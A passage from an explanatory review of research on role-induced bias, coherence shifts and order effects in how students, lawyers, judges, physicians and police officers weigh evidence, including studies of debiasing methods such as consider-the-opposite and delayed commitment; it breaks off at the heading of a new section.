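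Some researchers have tested practicing professionals. Others give students a professional role for an hour or so, which shows the effect of the role but not of years of practice. Auditors and salespeople distorted information almost as much in professional decisions as in choosing a restaurant, which suggests that expertise offers little protection.

### Students as prosecutors and defense counsel

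Role-induced bias is the tendency to see a case as stronger for the side one represents. Engel and Glöckner studied it with the case of Hans and the missing €5,200. In their first experiment, 149 students rated the pieces of evidence in unrelated stories. The researchers then randomly assigned each student the role of an intern for the prosecution or the defense. The students read the case file and spent 20 minutes outlining a pleading for their side.

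Once their role had ended, the students predicted how a real court would decide the case, with a €5 bonus for the right answer, and rated the evidence again. To determine the right answer, the researchers had asked four judges at a regional court in Oldenburg, Germany, how they would decide on the same evidence. Three would have convicted Hans and one would have acquitted him. A second experiment, with 92 students, raised the bonus to €100.

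| Measure | Prosecution, €5 | Defense, €5 | Prosecution, €100 | Defense, €100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted a conviction | 64% | 50% | 56% | 40% |
| Average estimate of the chance that Hans was guilty | 66% | 50% | 65% | 55% |
| Change in rating of incriminating evidence | +10 | −55 | +18 | −62 |
| Change in rating of exculpatory evidence | −125 | −16 | −96 | −39 |

The ratings ran from −500 to 500. The averages and standard errors in the paper imply that the ratings of students in the two roles moved apart by 0.4 to 0.8 standard deviations, a moderate to large effect. Students mostly discounted the evidence against their own side and rated the evidence for it about the same as before.

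The gap in predictions was less certain. It was only borderline significant in each experiment, even though the researchers tested for a difference in one direction only. Combining the two experiments gives 61% for the prosecution and 47% for the defense, a gap that chance would produce about one time in forty if roles had no effect. Biased predictions could still be right, and the prosecutors won the bonus more often because the judges happened to favor a conviction.

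The larger bonus didn't noticeably narrow the gap between the roles, although students spent longer on their predictions when €100 was at stake (about 40 seconds, compared with 24). But the researchers paid the bonus in only one case out of ten, so a correct prediction was worth €10 on average.

Selective search can't explain the results, because students in both roles looked up incriminating and exculpatory items about equally often. Engel and Glöckner found that the role's effect on predictions disappeared once they accounted for the changed ratings. They conclude that coherence shifts drive the bias. But the students gave their second ratings after making their predictions, so some may have adjusted the ratings to fit those predictions.

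In both experiments, the half of the students who took longer to make their predictions showed no reliable bias. Thinking longer may correct the bias, or less biased people may find the case harder and need more time. The researchers measured the time but did not control it, so they couldn't tell which explanation was right.

A third experiment, with only 29 students, gave them a reason to be accurate by letting them settle the case before the verdict. The prosecutor named the lowest fine he would accept, the defense counsel named the highest she would agree to, and if the two overlapped, Hans would pay the midpoint. Prosecutors asked for 70 daily fines on average and defense counsel offered 18, a gap of 1.9 standard deviations. Engel and Glöckner argue that neither side gained from exaggerating, because an extreme offer made a deal less likely. But an extreme offer also moved the midpoint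 in that side's favor, so some of the gap may have been haggling.

### What adversaries think of each other

An adversary also has to guess how the other side sees the case. In *The Adversarial Mindset*, Simon, Ahn and colleagues (2020) describe "myside bias", the tendency to judge one's own side too favorably, and "otherside bias", the tendency to assume that opponents distort the case in the opposite direction.

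They tested both in two experiments. According to Temple Law School's summary of the paper, participants read the same ambiguous evidence about whether an employee had stolen money. Some represented the employee and some the employer, while others advised the arbitrator and had to be fair to both. Those representing the employee interpreted the facts more favorably to the employee than those representing the employer did, and the neutral advisers fell in between. The advocates also overestimated how far their opponents' views differed from their own. A lawyer who makes this mistake may turn down talks that would have succeeded because she expects the other side to be unreasonable.

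Participants were considerably less biased when they estimated how a neutral authority would see the case. Simon and his coauthors take this as a sign that people partly know their own view is slanted. Engel and Glöckner's second experiment offers weak evidence of the same pattern. When students gave their own verdict, 54% of the prosecutors and 31% of the defense counsel chose conviction, a gap of 23 percentage points. When they predicted the court's decision, the gap was 16 points. Seven students whose own verdict differed from their prediction account for the difference between the two gaps.

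Telling people to be objective isn't enough to make them neutral. In 2008 Simon, Stenstrom and Read had participants investigate alleged cheating at a university, on behalf of either the university or the student, and told them to be objective. The side they were assigned still changed their verdicts by about 17 percentage points, and they came to want that side to win. O'Sullivan (2008) explains in *The Legal System's Structure and Objectivity* that the researchers wanted to compare Anglo-American investigations with those in continental Europe, where investigators are less tied to one side.

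### People trained to argue either side

American law schools teach that most legal questions have good arguments on both sides, which might make law students better than other people at stepping out of a role. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, tested this in his own classes at two leading law schools. Over six semesters, 391 students took part in mock Supreme Court arguments of a real insider-trading case, *United States v. Newman*. In each group of three, the students were assigned effectively at random to represent the government, represent the defendant, or play a justice. In most semesters they had at most 30 minutes to read and 10 minutes to argue, and then predicted who would win.

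Half of the students who had represented the government predicted that it would win, compared with 20% of those who had represented the defendant. The justices were in between, at 40%. The 30-point gap has a margin of error of about 11 points. It was about the same in the one semester when students learned their roles five days ahead. In the last two semesters, half of the students saw a reminder to answer as a "neutral, sober observer", but it didn't clearly help.

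Law students showed a gap about twice as large as the one among the German students in the Hans case. The two groups judged different cases and answered different questions, and nobody gave the *Newman* case to people without legal training, so the comparison doesn't show that legal training makes people more biased. Spamann points out that a minority of strongly biased students could have produced the average gap even if the majority were not biased at all.

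Some of the difference between the roles could be justified, because a student who spent half an hour looking for arguments for the government may have found good ones that her opponent missed. But everyone in a group heard both sides before predicting, and the students who played justices had no reason to look harder for arguments on either side.

Longer preparation doesn't seem to prevent overconfidence. In 2012 Zev Eigen and Yair Listokin surveyed law students at the end of moot court competitions at four American law schools. The students had typically spent more than 30 hours preparing over several weeks, and they too overestimated their side's chances.

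Competitive debaters get even more practice at defending positions they did not choose. Carnegie Mellon University announced the results of a study of more than 400 debaters from 58 countries at four competitions between 2019 and 2021. The organizers assigned sides at random and gave teams 15 minutes to prepare without research. By the time the debate began, the debaters had come to believe more in their assigned side. Their opinions did not converge after an hour of hearing the opposing arguments, and the difference remained when the researchers asked again a day later.

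This is the best evidence that the effect of a role can last. Engel and Glöckner tested their students only minutes after the role ended, and they cite research from 2008 in which ordinary coherence shifts faded after a while. The two findings may be compatible, since someone who has argued a position in public for an hour has rehearsed the reasons for it and may remember them better than someone who only read a case and gave a verdict.

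### Practicing lawyers and arbitrators

In 2010 Jane Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues asked 481 American attorneys to set a minimum goal for a case heading for trial and to estimate their chances of reaching it. The attorneys were overconfident overall, and those with more years of experience did no better. Spamann notes that studies of real cases share a weakness, because lawyers partly choose which side to work for, and a lawyer who believes in her client's case may have taken it for that reason. Overconfidence also doesn't show how the lawyers read the evidence, since they could have misjudged the jury or the other side's preparation.

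A 2008 study of settlement talks by Randall Kiser and colleagues had similar results. It compared offers that parties had rejected with what they later got at trial. A lawyer's years of litigation experience had no appreciable effect on how often rejecting the offer was a mistake. Lawyers with training and experience as mediators did better. Practice at seeing both sides of a dispute may have helped them, but people who see both sides easily may also be more likely to become mediators.

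Arbitrators are supposed to be neutral even when one party has appointed them. In an experiment with 266 participants from around the world, described in Disputing's *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration*, professional arbitrators favored the party that had appointed them. Because the researchers varied the appointment themselves, the result can't come from parties picking arbitrators who already agreed with them. It could come from loyalty, hope of another appointment, or a changed view of the evidence.

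*The Adversarial Bias* (2025), a review of research on American legal procedure, argues that adversarial roles skew legal actors' interpretations of evidence, their beliefs and their judgments toward the side they represent. Experiments with students support this well. There is also good evidence that practicing lawyers are too optimistic, but the idea that their optimism comes from skewed interpretations of evidence is mostly an inference from the student experiments, since few researchers have asked lawyers to rate the same items before and after taking a case.

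### Judges who have already decided something

Judges have no client, but they may have made earlier decisions about the same defendant. In Sweden a judge who orders someone's detention before trial may also preside over the trial. In 2019 Moa Lidén, Minna Gräns and Peter Juslin reported experiments in which Swedish judges assessed written criminal cases. The judges were more inclined to convict defendants whom they themselves had ordered detained than defendants whom a colleague had detained. The same team studied Swedish prosecutors, whose assessments leaned further toward guilt once they had decided to charge the suspect. (They also tested ways of reducing these effects.)

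The defendant is in detention whether the judge or a colleague ordered it, so detention itself can't explain the difference. But a judge who orders detention has usually found the evidence fairly strong. If she convicts more often later, she may partly be sticking to a sincere first reading, much as the woman choosing between posters had a preference that her first ratings missed. Detention is also a serious public act, and she would be uncomfortable if it proved unjustified. The Swedish results therefore fit cognitive dissonance at least as well as constraint satisfaction.

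In 2005 Andrew Wistrich, Chris Guthrie and Jeffrey Rachlinski reported that inadmissible information, such as a privileged conversation between a lawyer and a client, influenced the decisions of many sitting American judges. The judges did ignore a confession that the police had obtained in violation of the defendant's right to a lawyer. Training may therefore help when judges know the rule well and apply it often. These experiments measured decisions, so they do not show whether the inadmissible information also changed how judges viewed the other evidence.

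German criminal courts also use lay judges, ordinary citizens who sit alongside professional ones. Engel and Glöckner report that lay judges have a stronger preference for consistency than students do, and that coherence shifts are larger in people with that preference. Experiments with students may therefore underestimate the shifts in real courts. The argument is shaky, though, because the preference did not predict information distortion in consumer choices. The preference also rises with age, so lay judges may differ from students because they are older.

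### Physicians and the rival diagnosis

Physicians provide the most direct measurements of distortion in professionals. In 2012 Olga Kostopoulou and colleagues, including Russo, had British family physicians work through three written cases. Nurek and colleagues later used the same cases with two new groups:

| Complaint | Competing diagnoses |
| --- | --- |
| Fatigue | Diabetes or depression |
| Shortness of breath | Chronic lung disease or heart failure |
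| Chest pain | A muscle or bone problem, or a heart problem |

The physicians read three opening items that steered them toward a randomly chosen diagnosis, then four neutral ones. In 2012 the physicians rated each item on a single scale between the two diagnoses, and their distortion was among the lowest reported in any group. The certainty scale had ten points on either side of the middle, and each additional point of certainty about the leading diagnosis went with 0.3 points more distortion of the next item.

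Nurek and colleagues used a separate 11-point scale for each diagnosis. In their first study, 96 physicians worked through the cases and 43 provided the baseline. The 96 rated an item's support for the trailing diagnosis 0.89 points too low on average (0.73 standard deviations). They rated its support for the leading diagnosis only 0.20 points too high, which could have been due to chance. In the second study, 85 physicians served as their own baselines, and the figures were 0.82 and 0.09.

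Nurek and colleagues suggest two reasons why physicians discount unwelcome evidence, but tested neither. Physicians learn to list several possible diagnoses and then rule them out, so they may look mainly for reasons to drop a diagnosis. They may also be reluctant to overstate the case for any diagnosis because a mistake could harm the patient. The students who played prosecutor and defense counsel also discounted unwelcome evidence despite having no medical training, so the explanation may not be specific to medicine.

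The averages also obscure large differences between individuals. In the first study, 31 physicians mainly weakened the trailing diagnosis, 17 mainly strengthened the leading one, and the remaining 48 showed no reliable difference. Each physician tended to do the same thing in all three cases. Neither a personal need for structure nor a fear of making mistakes predicted how much a physician distorted the evidence.

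The last case that each physician saw ended with three items that strongly supported the other diagnosis. The evidence as a whole now favored neither, so the best answer was that both were equally likely. In the 2012 study, only 6% of the physicians said so, and 49% still preferred the diagnosis they had started with. In the two later studies combined, 12% gave the balanced answer, 34% kept their first diagnosis, and 54% came to prefer the one that the final items supported. Rating each diagnosis separately may have made the evidence for the rival harder to dismiss.

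Boyle and Purdon (2019) warn in *The information distortion bias* that distortion can make a diagnosis hard to overturn and leave a physician more certain of it than she should be. She might stop looking too early, order unnecessary tests or start the wrong treatment.

Medical training may explain the low scores in 2012, but so may other differences in the people or the task, since the comparison is between physicians diagnosing patients and shoppers choosing backpacks or restaurants. No lay people judged the medical cases, and they could hardly have done so, because they would not know what the symptoms meant. The physicians in the first study had between 0 and 36 years of experience in family medicine, but Nurek and colleagues did not report whether the more experienced ones distorted less. About half of the physicians the researchers emailed took part, and those who volunteer for research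 on diagnosis may be unusually careful.

A fairer test would compare physicians with medical students who know enough to understand the cases, or compare physicians' medical and nonmedical decisions, as Russo and his coauthors did with auditors and salespeople. Their study comes closest to directly comparing professionals with other people. For judges and lawyers, an obvious experiment would be to give the same case to practitioners, law students and members of the public, and have them rate the evidence before and after deciding.

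### From written cases to real hearings

Written cases probably exaggerate how often a leaning decides the outcome. Researchers balance the evidence in them almost evenly, so a small shift is enough to change a verdict. Many real defendants are plainly guilty on the evidence, and many patients have symptoms that fit only one common illness. The four judges in Oldenburg read the same file and didn't all agree, so on a real panel at least one would have had to defend a different reading. A physician can also order another test or see how the patient responds to treatment.

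In other ways written cases probably understate the problem. Engel and Glöckner removed their students' reasons to be partisan before asking for predictions, whereas a real lawyer has a client, a fee and a reputation at stake throughout the case. A witness's hesitation or tone of voice leaves more room for interpretation than a typed summary. Professionals also decide which questions to ask next, so selective search can add to the distortion. An experiment with a fixed file prevents this.

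Spamann also had his students predict the result after they had argued the case, whereas a lawyer usually advises her client before any hearing, when she has done less to persuade herself. But she typically learns about the case from the client who is hiring her, so she never reads it without a side. In 1995 Linda Babcock and colleagues showed with a simulated lawsuit that the usual bias depended on people knowing their role when they read the case.

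Having to give written reasons could reduce coherence shifts or strengthen them. Engel and Glöckner think it should help if careful deliberation reduces the bias. But they also suggest that outlining a pleading made their students elaborate the story that favored their own side. A judge who writes an opinion after settling on a verdict is doing something similar, and the finished opinion describes the evidence as it looked to her at the end.

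An appeal court reads the trial judge's description of the evidence along with her verdict, so its judges also begin with a favored verdict. The losing side's lawyer will point out evidence that the trial judge played down, which gives the appeal judges a rival interpretation that participants in an experiment rarely get. This probably works better when the appeal judges examine more of the original evidence themselves, because the trial judge may have found a witness credible until she began to favor the other side, and then called the witness unconvincing.

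## How the order of evidence settles which side gains the lead

A judge who reads the prosecution's evidence first will probably lean toward guilt at first, and one who reads the defense's evidence first will probably lean toward acquittal. If each then interprets the rest of the file to fit that leaning, the reading order could decide the case. A primacy effect occurs when information has more influence because it comes early, and a recency effect when it has more because it comes late.

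Coherence shifts seem to imply primacy, since the side that takes an early lead gets the benefit of the doubt on every later item. But Engel, Glöckner and Timme (2017) point out in *Defendant Should Have the Last Word* that the same theory could explain recency. People pay most attention to the evidence they have just heard, which may give it extra weight when they try to make sense of the whole case.

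### One network, two predictions

The earlier network of two arguments and two verdicts can produce either effect. It settled on guilt, at an activation of 0.83, because argument A (for guilt) had slightly more outside support than argument B (for innocence). Suppose the juror then learns something that raises B's outside support from 0.01 to 0.20, ten times that of A. Under the same update rule, B's activation rises from −0.75 to 0.66 and A's falls to 0.38, but guilt's falls only to 0.77. The juror now accepts the argument for innocence but still convicts. If B had had that much support from the start, the network would have settled on innocence.

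The result is different if the juror reads the whole file before she starts to settle on a verdict. Suppose the two arguments are equally strong, but the one she read last gets an extra 0.01 of support because it is fresher in her mind. The network then settles on the verdict that argument supports.

The prediction therefore depends on how soon people start to settle on a verdict and how much extra weight they give the latest item because their attention is on it. The theory doesn't specify either in advance, so it is compatible with both results.

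### The belief-adjustment model

In 1992 Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed a more definite account, the belief-adjustment model, which does not involve coherence. A person starts with a belief and adjusts it for each new item. As Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, explain, the model includes a contrast effect: the more strongly people believe something, the more a negative item lowers their belief and the less a positive item raises it. In a simple version, with beliefs and strengths between 0 and 1:

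*after a supporting item: new belief = old belief + (1 − old belief) × strength*

*after an opposing item: new belief = old belief − old belief × strength*

A juror whose belief in guilt starts at 0.50 moves up to 0.75 after hearing an incriminating item with a strength of 0.5. An exculpatory item of the same strength then halves her belief to 0.375. In the opposite order, she drops to 0.25 and then rises to 0.625. The final beliefs differ by 25 percentage points, and in this version the gap always equals the product of the two strengths. Two incriminating items lead to the same belief in either order. Under Bayes' rule, order makes no difference in either case, as long as each item's likelihood ratio stays the same.

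*Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) found the predicted recency effect with conflicting evidence, even after people had been trained in the task. The effect was larger when the items were further apart in value. *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010) suggests that practice doesn't prevent order effects either. People learned from a series of trials how reliable two clues were, a plane's route and its identification, and used them to classify planes as hostile or commercial. The results generally agreed with the model.

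Hogarth and Einhorn also predicted when primacy should occur. When people state their belief after every item, the contrast affects each update, which produces recency. When they give a single judgment after a few simple items, they start from the first and adjust once for all the others, which produces primacy. If the items are complex, people find it easier to update as they go, even when not asked to, so recency returns. In a long series, later items change people's beliefs less, which favors primacy.

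Courtroom experiments only partly support these predictions. In 1998 José Kerstholt and Janet Jackson had some people estimate the probability of guilt after each piece of evidence and others only at the end. The first group showed recency, as predicted. The second group showed recency only if they had received background information, and did not show the primacy predicted for them. In 1969 Vernon Stone had mock jurors mark a tentative verdict after reading each side's case. He found a clear primacy effect, although the model predicts recency when people judge at each stage.

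### The missing money in three orders

Engel, Timme and Glöckner (2020) returned to the case of Hans and the missing €5,200 in *Coherence-Based Reasoning and Order Effects in Legal Judgments*, the published version of their 2017 paper. Participants judged the case online under a reasonable-doubt instruction and saw each item of evidence only once. In Study 1, some of the 221 participants read five incriminating items first and most of the exculpatory evidence near the end. The others read a sequence that mostly alternated between the two sides. Halfway through, the researchers asked roughly half of the participants which verdict they were leaning toward and told them the answer was not binding.

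Participants who read the incriminating evidence first thought Hans less likely to be guilty than those who read the evidence in a balanced order. Among participants who had not stated a leaning, the average estimates were 52% and 64%. They also convicted him less often (27% against 37%), but across all participants the difference in verdicts could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.21).

Study 2, with 332 participants, added a group who read the exculpatory evidence first. The paper's regression results imply the following percentages:

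| Order of evidence | Leaned toward guilt halfway | Convicted after stating a leaning | Convicted without stating one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incriminating first | 60% | 33% | 28% |
| Balanced | 27% | 45% | 41% |
| Exculpatory first | 12% | 58% | 55% |

Hearing the incriminating evidence last instead of first raised the conviction rate by about 25 percentage points, a difference that would very rarely arise by chance. Stating a leaning had no reliable effect on verdicts and did not make the early evidence more influential.

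Engel and colleagues are too reassuring when they conclude that people correct for the bias in their provisional view, so courts need not worry about judges who assess a case early. People should revise a leaning based on half of the evidence. But everyone in the study had read much the same evidence by the end, so a full correction would have brought the groups to similar conviction rates. Instead, the group most inclined to convict halfway through became the least inclined.

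Participants shifted their ratings of the evidence toward their verdicts, by an average of 0.42 points in Study 1 and 0.57 in Study 2, on a scale from −5 to 5. But the shifts were about the same size in every order. Engel and colleagues found that the shifts did not explain how order affected judgments, and suggested that coherence-based models may need to give more weight to recency. However, participants rated the evidence only before the case and after the verdict, so if someone interpreted the sixth item to fit an early leaning and later changed sides, the final ratings might not show it.

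The researchers chose this question because courts differ over who speaks last. In American federal trials, the prosecution may answer the defense's closing argument, while in Germany the defendant has the last word. Engel and colleagues recommend the German rule as a protection against wrongful convictions. Their experiment supports this only indirectly, because they varied the order of the evidence, not of the closing arguments, which juries hear after they have heard the evidence at length. The figures stated in their version of the case, when combined formally, also put the probability of Hans's guilt above 99.9%, so giving him the last word reduced convictions that the figures justified. To see whether it prevents wrongful convictions, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with a weak case.

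Order may also matter less for closing recommendations than for evidence. In a preregistered experiment with 475 German law students, *Combined Anchoring* found that the prosecution's and the defense's recommendations both influenced the students' decisions, but that their order did not.

### Giving the worse option a head start

Studies of consumer choices more often find primacy. In *Leader-Driven Primacy*, Carlson, Meloy and Russo (2006) made one brand the early leader by presenting the information that favored it first. More people then chose that brand, even in a study where one of the brands was inferior.

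Russo, Carlson and Meloy (2006), in *Choosing an Inferior Alternative*, tried to make people choose a restaurant that they considered worse. In a first session, they used each person's choices to construct a pair of restaurants in which one was inferior by that person's own standards. Two weeks later, the same people read about the pair one set of features at a time and then chose between them. When the researchers arranged the information to favor the inferior restaurant, 62% chose it, compared with 41% when they favored neither. People who chose the inferior restaurant were just as confident as those who chose the better one, and their estimates of how much they had distorted the information were unrelated to how much they had actually distorted it.

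The relevant effect is the increase from 41% to 62%. The 41% is surprisingly high, which suggests that many people had only a weak preference or were in the mood for something different two weeks later. Perfors explains in *Making bad choices, again* that the researchers put the feature that most favored the inferior restaurant first and the second most favorable last, to take advantage of recency. They also paired the better restaurant's strengths with less favorable features. The result shows that someone who controls the presentation can change people's choices, but not how much of the change came from the opening item.

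The earlier experiment in which 515 students chose between risky options better isolates the effect of the first item. *Assessing the sensitivity of information distortion to four potential influences* (Miller, DeKay and colleagues, 2013) balanced a strong first item favoring one option with a strong fourth item favoring the other, so everyone saw the same facts and only their order varied. People chose a given option 65% of the time when the first item favored it and 38% when it favored the other option. Distorted readings of the later items accounted for a little over half of this difference.

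In *Sizing up information distortion*, DeKay, Sorenson and Stone (2011) measured how much such a head start is worth. In their first experiment, with 397 people, distortion of the later items changed the difference between the values people put on two gambles by 27% of the gambles' average expected value (the average payoff over many plays). In the second, with 791 people, they improved the trailing gamble on a later item until it made up for the other's early lead, which took an improvement worth 31% of the average expected value. For gambles worth about $10, that is about $3.10. With a smaller improvement, people could still favor a gamble that was objectively worse.

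A similar pattern appears when people score a contest as they watch it. In 1991 Tyszka and Wielochowski had judges award points to two boxers over three rounds and varied the order of the rounds. Boxers who looked like winners early received more points later, including in rounds they objectively lost. A contrast effect would have lowered their later scores, since an ordinary round should look worse after a brilliant one.

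### When each effect is more likely

Judging evidence as it arrives is not enough to produce recency. The people who chose between gambles and scored the boxing match gave ratings at every stage, the condition under which the belief-adjustment model predicts recency, and still favored the early leader. The type of question may matter more. Asking how probable something is invites people to move a number up or down, whereas asking which option is ahead gives them a side to support. In *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*, Wojciechowski, White and colleagues use "evaluation bias" to mean bias that comes from making a judgment rather than only observing the information. Stating a leaning in Hans's case produced no such bias on average, but the researchers asked people to state one only once.

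A strong opening item makes primacy more likely because it gives nearly everyone a leader. In the gamble experiment, 98% of those who understood the first item named the gamble it favored as the leader. After five incriminating items, only 60% of participants leaned toward convicting Hans, so many had no early belief in his guilt to defend. The group that read the exculpatory evidence first fits this explanation less well, since 88% leaned toward acquittal halfway through but more than half convicted him in the end. But under a reasonable-doubt instruction, leaning toward acquittal may mean only that the prosecution has not yet proved its case.

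An early leader also does not guarantee primacy if the contrary evidence is too strong to explain away. Distortion reduces the effect of an opposing item, while contrast increases it. In the belief-adjustment example, the juror moved to 0.75 after the incriminating item, or to 0.25 after the exculpatory one, then heard an opposing item with a strength of 0.5. If her leaning reduced its apparent strength to one third, she would end at 0.50 in both orders, so primacy here requires her to discount the second item by more than a third. That is easier when the item is ambiguous, and more likely when she is already confident, since confidence increases distortion.

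According to Hogarth and Einhorn, complex evidence should favor recency, and the details of Hans's alibi are more complex than the odds of a gamble. The effect of length is harder to assess. Hogarth and Einhorn counted up to a dozen items as a short series, and all of these experiments fall within that range. A trial lasting weeks might favor primacy because jurors tire and pay less attention to new evidence, or recency because they forget what they heard first.

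How researchers group the evidence may explain more of the disagreement. In the consumer studies, each item usually compares both options on one feature, so the current favorite can influence every comparison. Miller and colleagues report that when Carlson and his coauthors put all the information about each option on its own page, the early leader no longer affected the final choice. Evidence in court is similarly grouped by side, since it usually comes from one side at a time. Nobody seems to have tested whether this difference in grouping is why the legal experiments found recency and the consumer studies found primacy.

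Average results can also hide opposite effects in different people. When the final evidence contradicted the physicians' first diagnosis, some switched to the other diagnosis and some did not. In 1990 Saul Kassin and colleagues showed mock jurors an ambiguous piece of evidence, with one side's explanation either before or after it. The explanation influenced people who enjoy thinking hard more when it came first, and other people more when it came afterward. A jury with both kinds could show no overall order effect, even though the order had influenced most of its members.

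## Consider-the-opposite, delayed commitment and other attempts to reduce the shift

An early leaning can reinforce itself at several points, so researchers have tried to interrupt it at different stages. Some procedures are designed to keep people from favoring a verdict early, or at least from announcing which one they favor. Others change how people read and rate each piece of evidence, or make them question their verdict before it is final. Telling people to be fair or try harder has helped least.

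### Keeping a leader from forming

Under delayed commitment, people do not state a leaning until they have assessed all the evidence. After hearing the prosecution's case, for example, a judge would not say which way she was leaning, even informally. The idea is that she would then have no position to defend.

Withholding a leaning made little difference in experiments that compared people who stated one with people who did not. Students in the libel case shifted about as much when they rated the arguments before naming a side. In Hans's case, asking mock jurors for a leaning halfway through had no reliable effect on their verdicts. Ratings also shift among people who don't expect to decide anything, so a rule against announcing a leaning can't remove the cause of the shift.

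Telling people not to decide yet doesn't prevent the shift either. In *It Must Have Been Him*, Carbone (2015) gave 306 students a murder case with three items of evidence for each side and asked them to hold off on a final decision because more evidence was coming. The students said which way they were leaning, then rated two neutral items, some phone records and a questionable alibi, from −7 (strongly implies innocence) to 7 (strongly implies guilt). Those leaning toward guilt rated the items 2.20 on average, and those leaning toward acquittal rated them −0.84. Before reading about the case, the same two groups had rated similar items 1.00 and −0.55, so the gap between them roughly doubled.

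Delay may matter more when the early step is an official act, such as a detention order. In experiments with Swedish judges, Lidén (2019) reported in *‘Guilty, no doubt’*, judges were less likely to convict a detained defendant if a different judge had ordered the detention.

Lidén, Gräns and Juslin, in *The Presumption of Guilt in Suspect Interrogations*, tried a similar change with 60 Swedish police officers, who prepared to question suspects in 12 written cases. In four cases the officers decided themselves whether to apprehend the suspect. In the other eight they learned that a colleague or a prosecutor had already decided. They then wrote six questions and rated how much they trusted the suspect's denial or confession. Evaluators who did not know the decision rated the questions from 1 (presumes innocence) to 7 (presumes guilt). Sixty students later did the same task with fewer questions.

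The table shows how much apprehending a suspect raised the presumption of guilt in the officers' questions, and how much it lowered trust in the suspect on a seven-point scale.

| Who decided | Rise in officers' presumption of guilt | Drop in officers' trust | Drop in students' trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The participant | 1.08 | 0.83 | 1.02 |
| A colleague | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| A prosecutor | 0.65 | −0.26 | 0.49 |

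When someone else had made the decision, officers' trust in apprehended suspects fell little or not at all, and students' trust fell at most half as much as when they had decided themselves. The officers' questions changed less, and the improvement was not reliable in the stricter comparisons.

Some of the difference in trust would appear without any bias. An officer who distrusts a suspect on first reading is more likely to apprehend him, and will probably still distrust him when he denies the crime. Lidén and colleagues checked that the officers had not apprehended suspects mainly in the cases that generally drew more accusing questions, but that check can't detect one officer's reaction to one suspect.

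The decisions by colleagues and prosecutors are a cleaner test, because the researchers set them in advance. These decisions still made the officers' questions more accusing. A new investigator can therefore pick up an earlier investigator's or prosecutor's leaning if she knows about it. The researchers did not test hiding the earlier decision, because they thought this would barely be practical in a real investigation.

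Disagreement within a group can also keep one option from becoming the favorite. In 2012 Boyle, Hanlon and Russo formed groups whose members had opposed preferences. The conflict limited distortion for a while, but distortion rose quickly once the group reached a consensus. A formal debate might limit distortion for longer, because one participant has the job of disagreeing until the end.

Courts could also shorten the time during which only one side has made its case. In another experiment, Carbone had some mock jurors read the defense's case immediately after the prosecution's and others read it after a delay. Reading it immediately seemed to reduce the shifts, but only among jurors who acquitted, and the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

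### Reading each item from the other side

Consider-the-opposite is an instruction to work out how the evidence could support the other conclusion. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, argued that several biases come from failing to consider possibilities that conflict with one's current view. In their first experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read studies with conflicting results on deterrence, as in the 1979 experiment on belief polarization.

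The researchers told some participants to be as objective and unbiased as possible. They told others to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. A third group received neither instruction.

The people told to be fair still favored the study that agreed with them, and their opinions still polarized, much as in the group given no instruction. Those who considered the opposite showed no reliable sign of either effect. In a second experiment, participants chose questions to find out whether someone had a particular personality. Materials that drew attention to the opposite personality reduced the bias in their questions more than an instruction to be fair did.

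The comparison with the fairness instruction helps to rule out the possibility that participants were just doing what they thought the researchers wanted. If they were, "Be unbiased" should have worked at least as well, because it is a plainer hint. A more likely explanation is that most people already think they are being fair and don't know what to do differently, whereas considering the opposite gives them a specific question to answer. But these participants had firm opinions about the death penalty before they read anything, so the experiment doesn't show that considering the opposite works on a leaning that is only beginning to form.

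Carbone tested a related instruction in his murder case. After each item, half of the students imagined being the opposing attorney and wrote down its flaws and any other explanations for it. He expected this to make their ratings less extreme. Instead, these were the average ratings of the six main items after the verdict:

| Verdict | Wrote down flaws | Did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guilty | 2.05 | 1.72 |
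| Not guilty | −1.71 | −1.17 |

The gap between the two verdicts was 3.8 points among students who wrote down flaws and 2.9 among the others. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09), but writing down flaws was meant to make the gap smaller, not larger. Students who had listed at least seven flaws in total were no less extreme than those who had listed fewer.

Having people look for flaws in all the evidence may not reduce the shift. A student who leans toward guilt can list a weakness in the fingerprint evidence and another in the testimony that clears the defendant, then take only the second seriously. She now has a written reason to dismiss the testimony. The question Lord and his coauthors used makes this harder, because to answer it she has to apply the same standard to both results.

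Another approach is to make people more argumentative in general. In 2018 Anne-Sophie Chaxel and Yegyu Han reported that a counterargument mindset, a readiness to argue against whatever one reads, reduced distortion before a choice. One advantage is that nobody needs to know which option a person favors. But the mindset may be hard to sustain in a long trial, and someone who argues with everything could also resist good evidence.

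### Rating items before seeing the whole

People can also rate each item before they form an overall picture that could influence their ratings. In 2004 Kurt Carlson and Lisa Klein Pearo found that people distorted product information less while choosing if they had valued its components beforehand.

Rating the evidence early is not enough, however. The students in the libel case and in Carbone's murder case had all first rated the evidence in unrelated stories, and their ratings still shifted. One likely reason is that they did not look at their first ratings again. When Carbone later asked students who had convicted the defendant to recall those ratings, they remembered an average of 1.66, but the actual average was 0.47. Their ratings after the verdict averaged 1.85.

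A judge who wanted to benefit from her first assessments would therefore have to write them down and use them. She could still change one if she could name a new fact that justified the change, such as the time of the last bus in the burglary case.

In the police study, Lidén and colleagues also tried dividing up the work another way, by giving participants a list of 12 questions for each case, half neutral and half presuming guilt, and asking them to choose six. The officers chose about two guilt-presuming questions on average, whether or not the suspect had been taken into custody. But they had always written their own questions before seeing the list, so in a third experiment 30 students only wrote questions and another 30 only chose them.

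Apprehending a suspect raised the presumption of guilt by about 0.7 points among students who wrote their own questions and by 0.1 among those who chose from a list. The researchers think the list helped because choosing questions is less demanding than inventing them, which leaves more attention for noticing bias. But the list also gave students neutral questions they might never have thought of, which could also explain the results.

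The researchers emphasize a much larger effect, an overall score of 4.07 for written questions compared with 2.34 for chosen ones. But the first score is an average rating of how accusing the questions were, minus one point, while the second is a count of accusing questions. The effect of apprehension within each group is better evidence because it doesn't depend on comparing the two measures. That effect concerns what people ask a suspect, which is part of how they search for evidence. It doesn't show that a list would change how they interpret his answers.

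### Questioning the verdict before it is final

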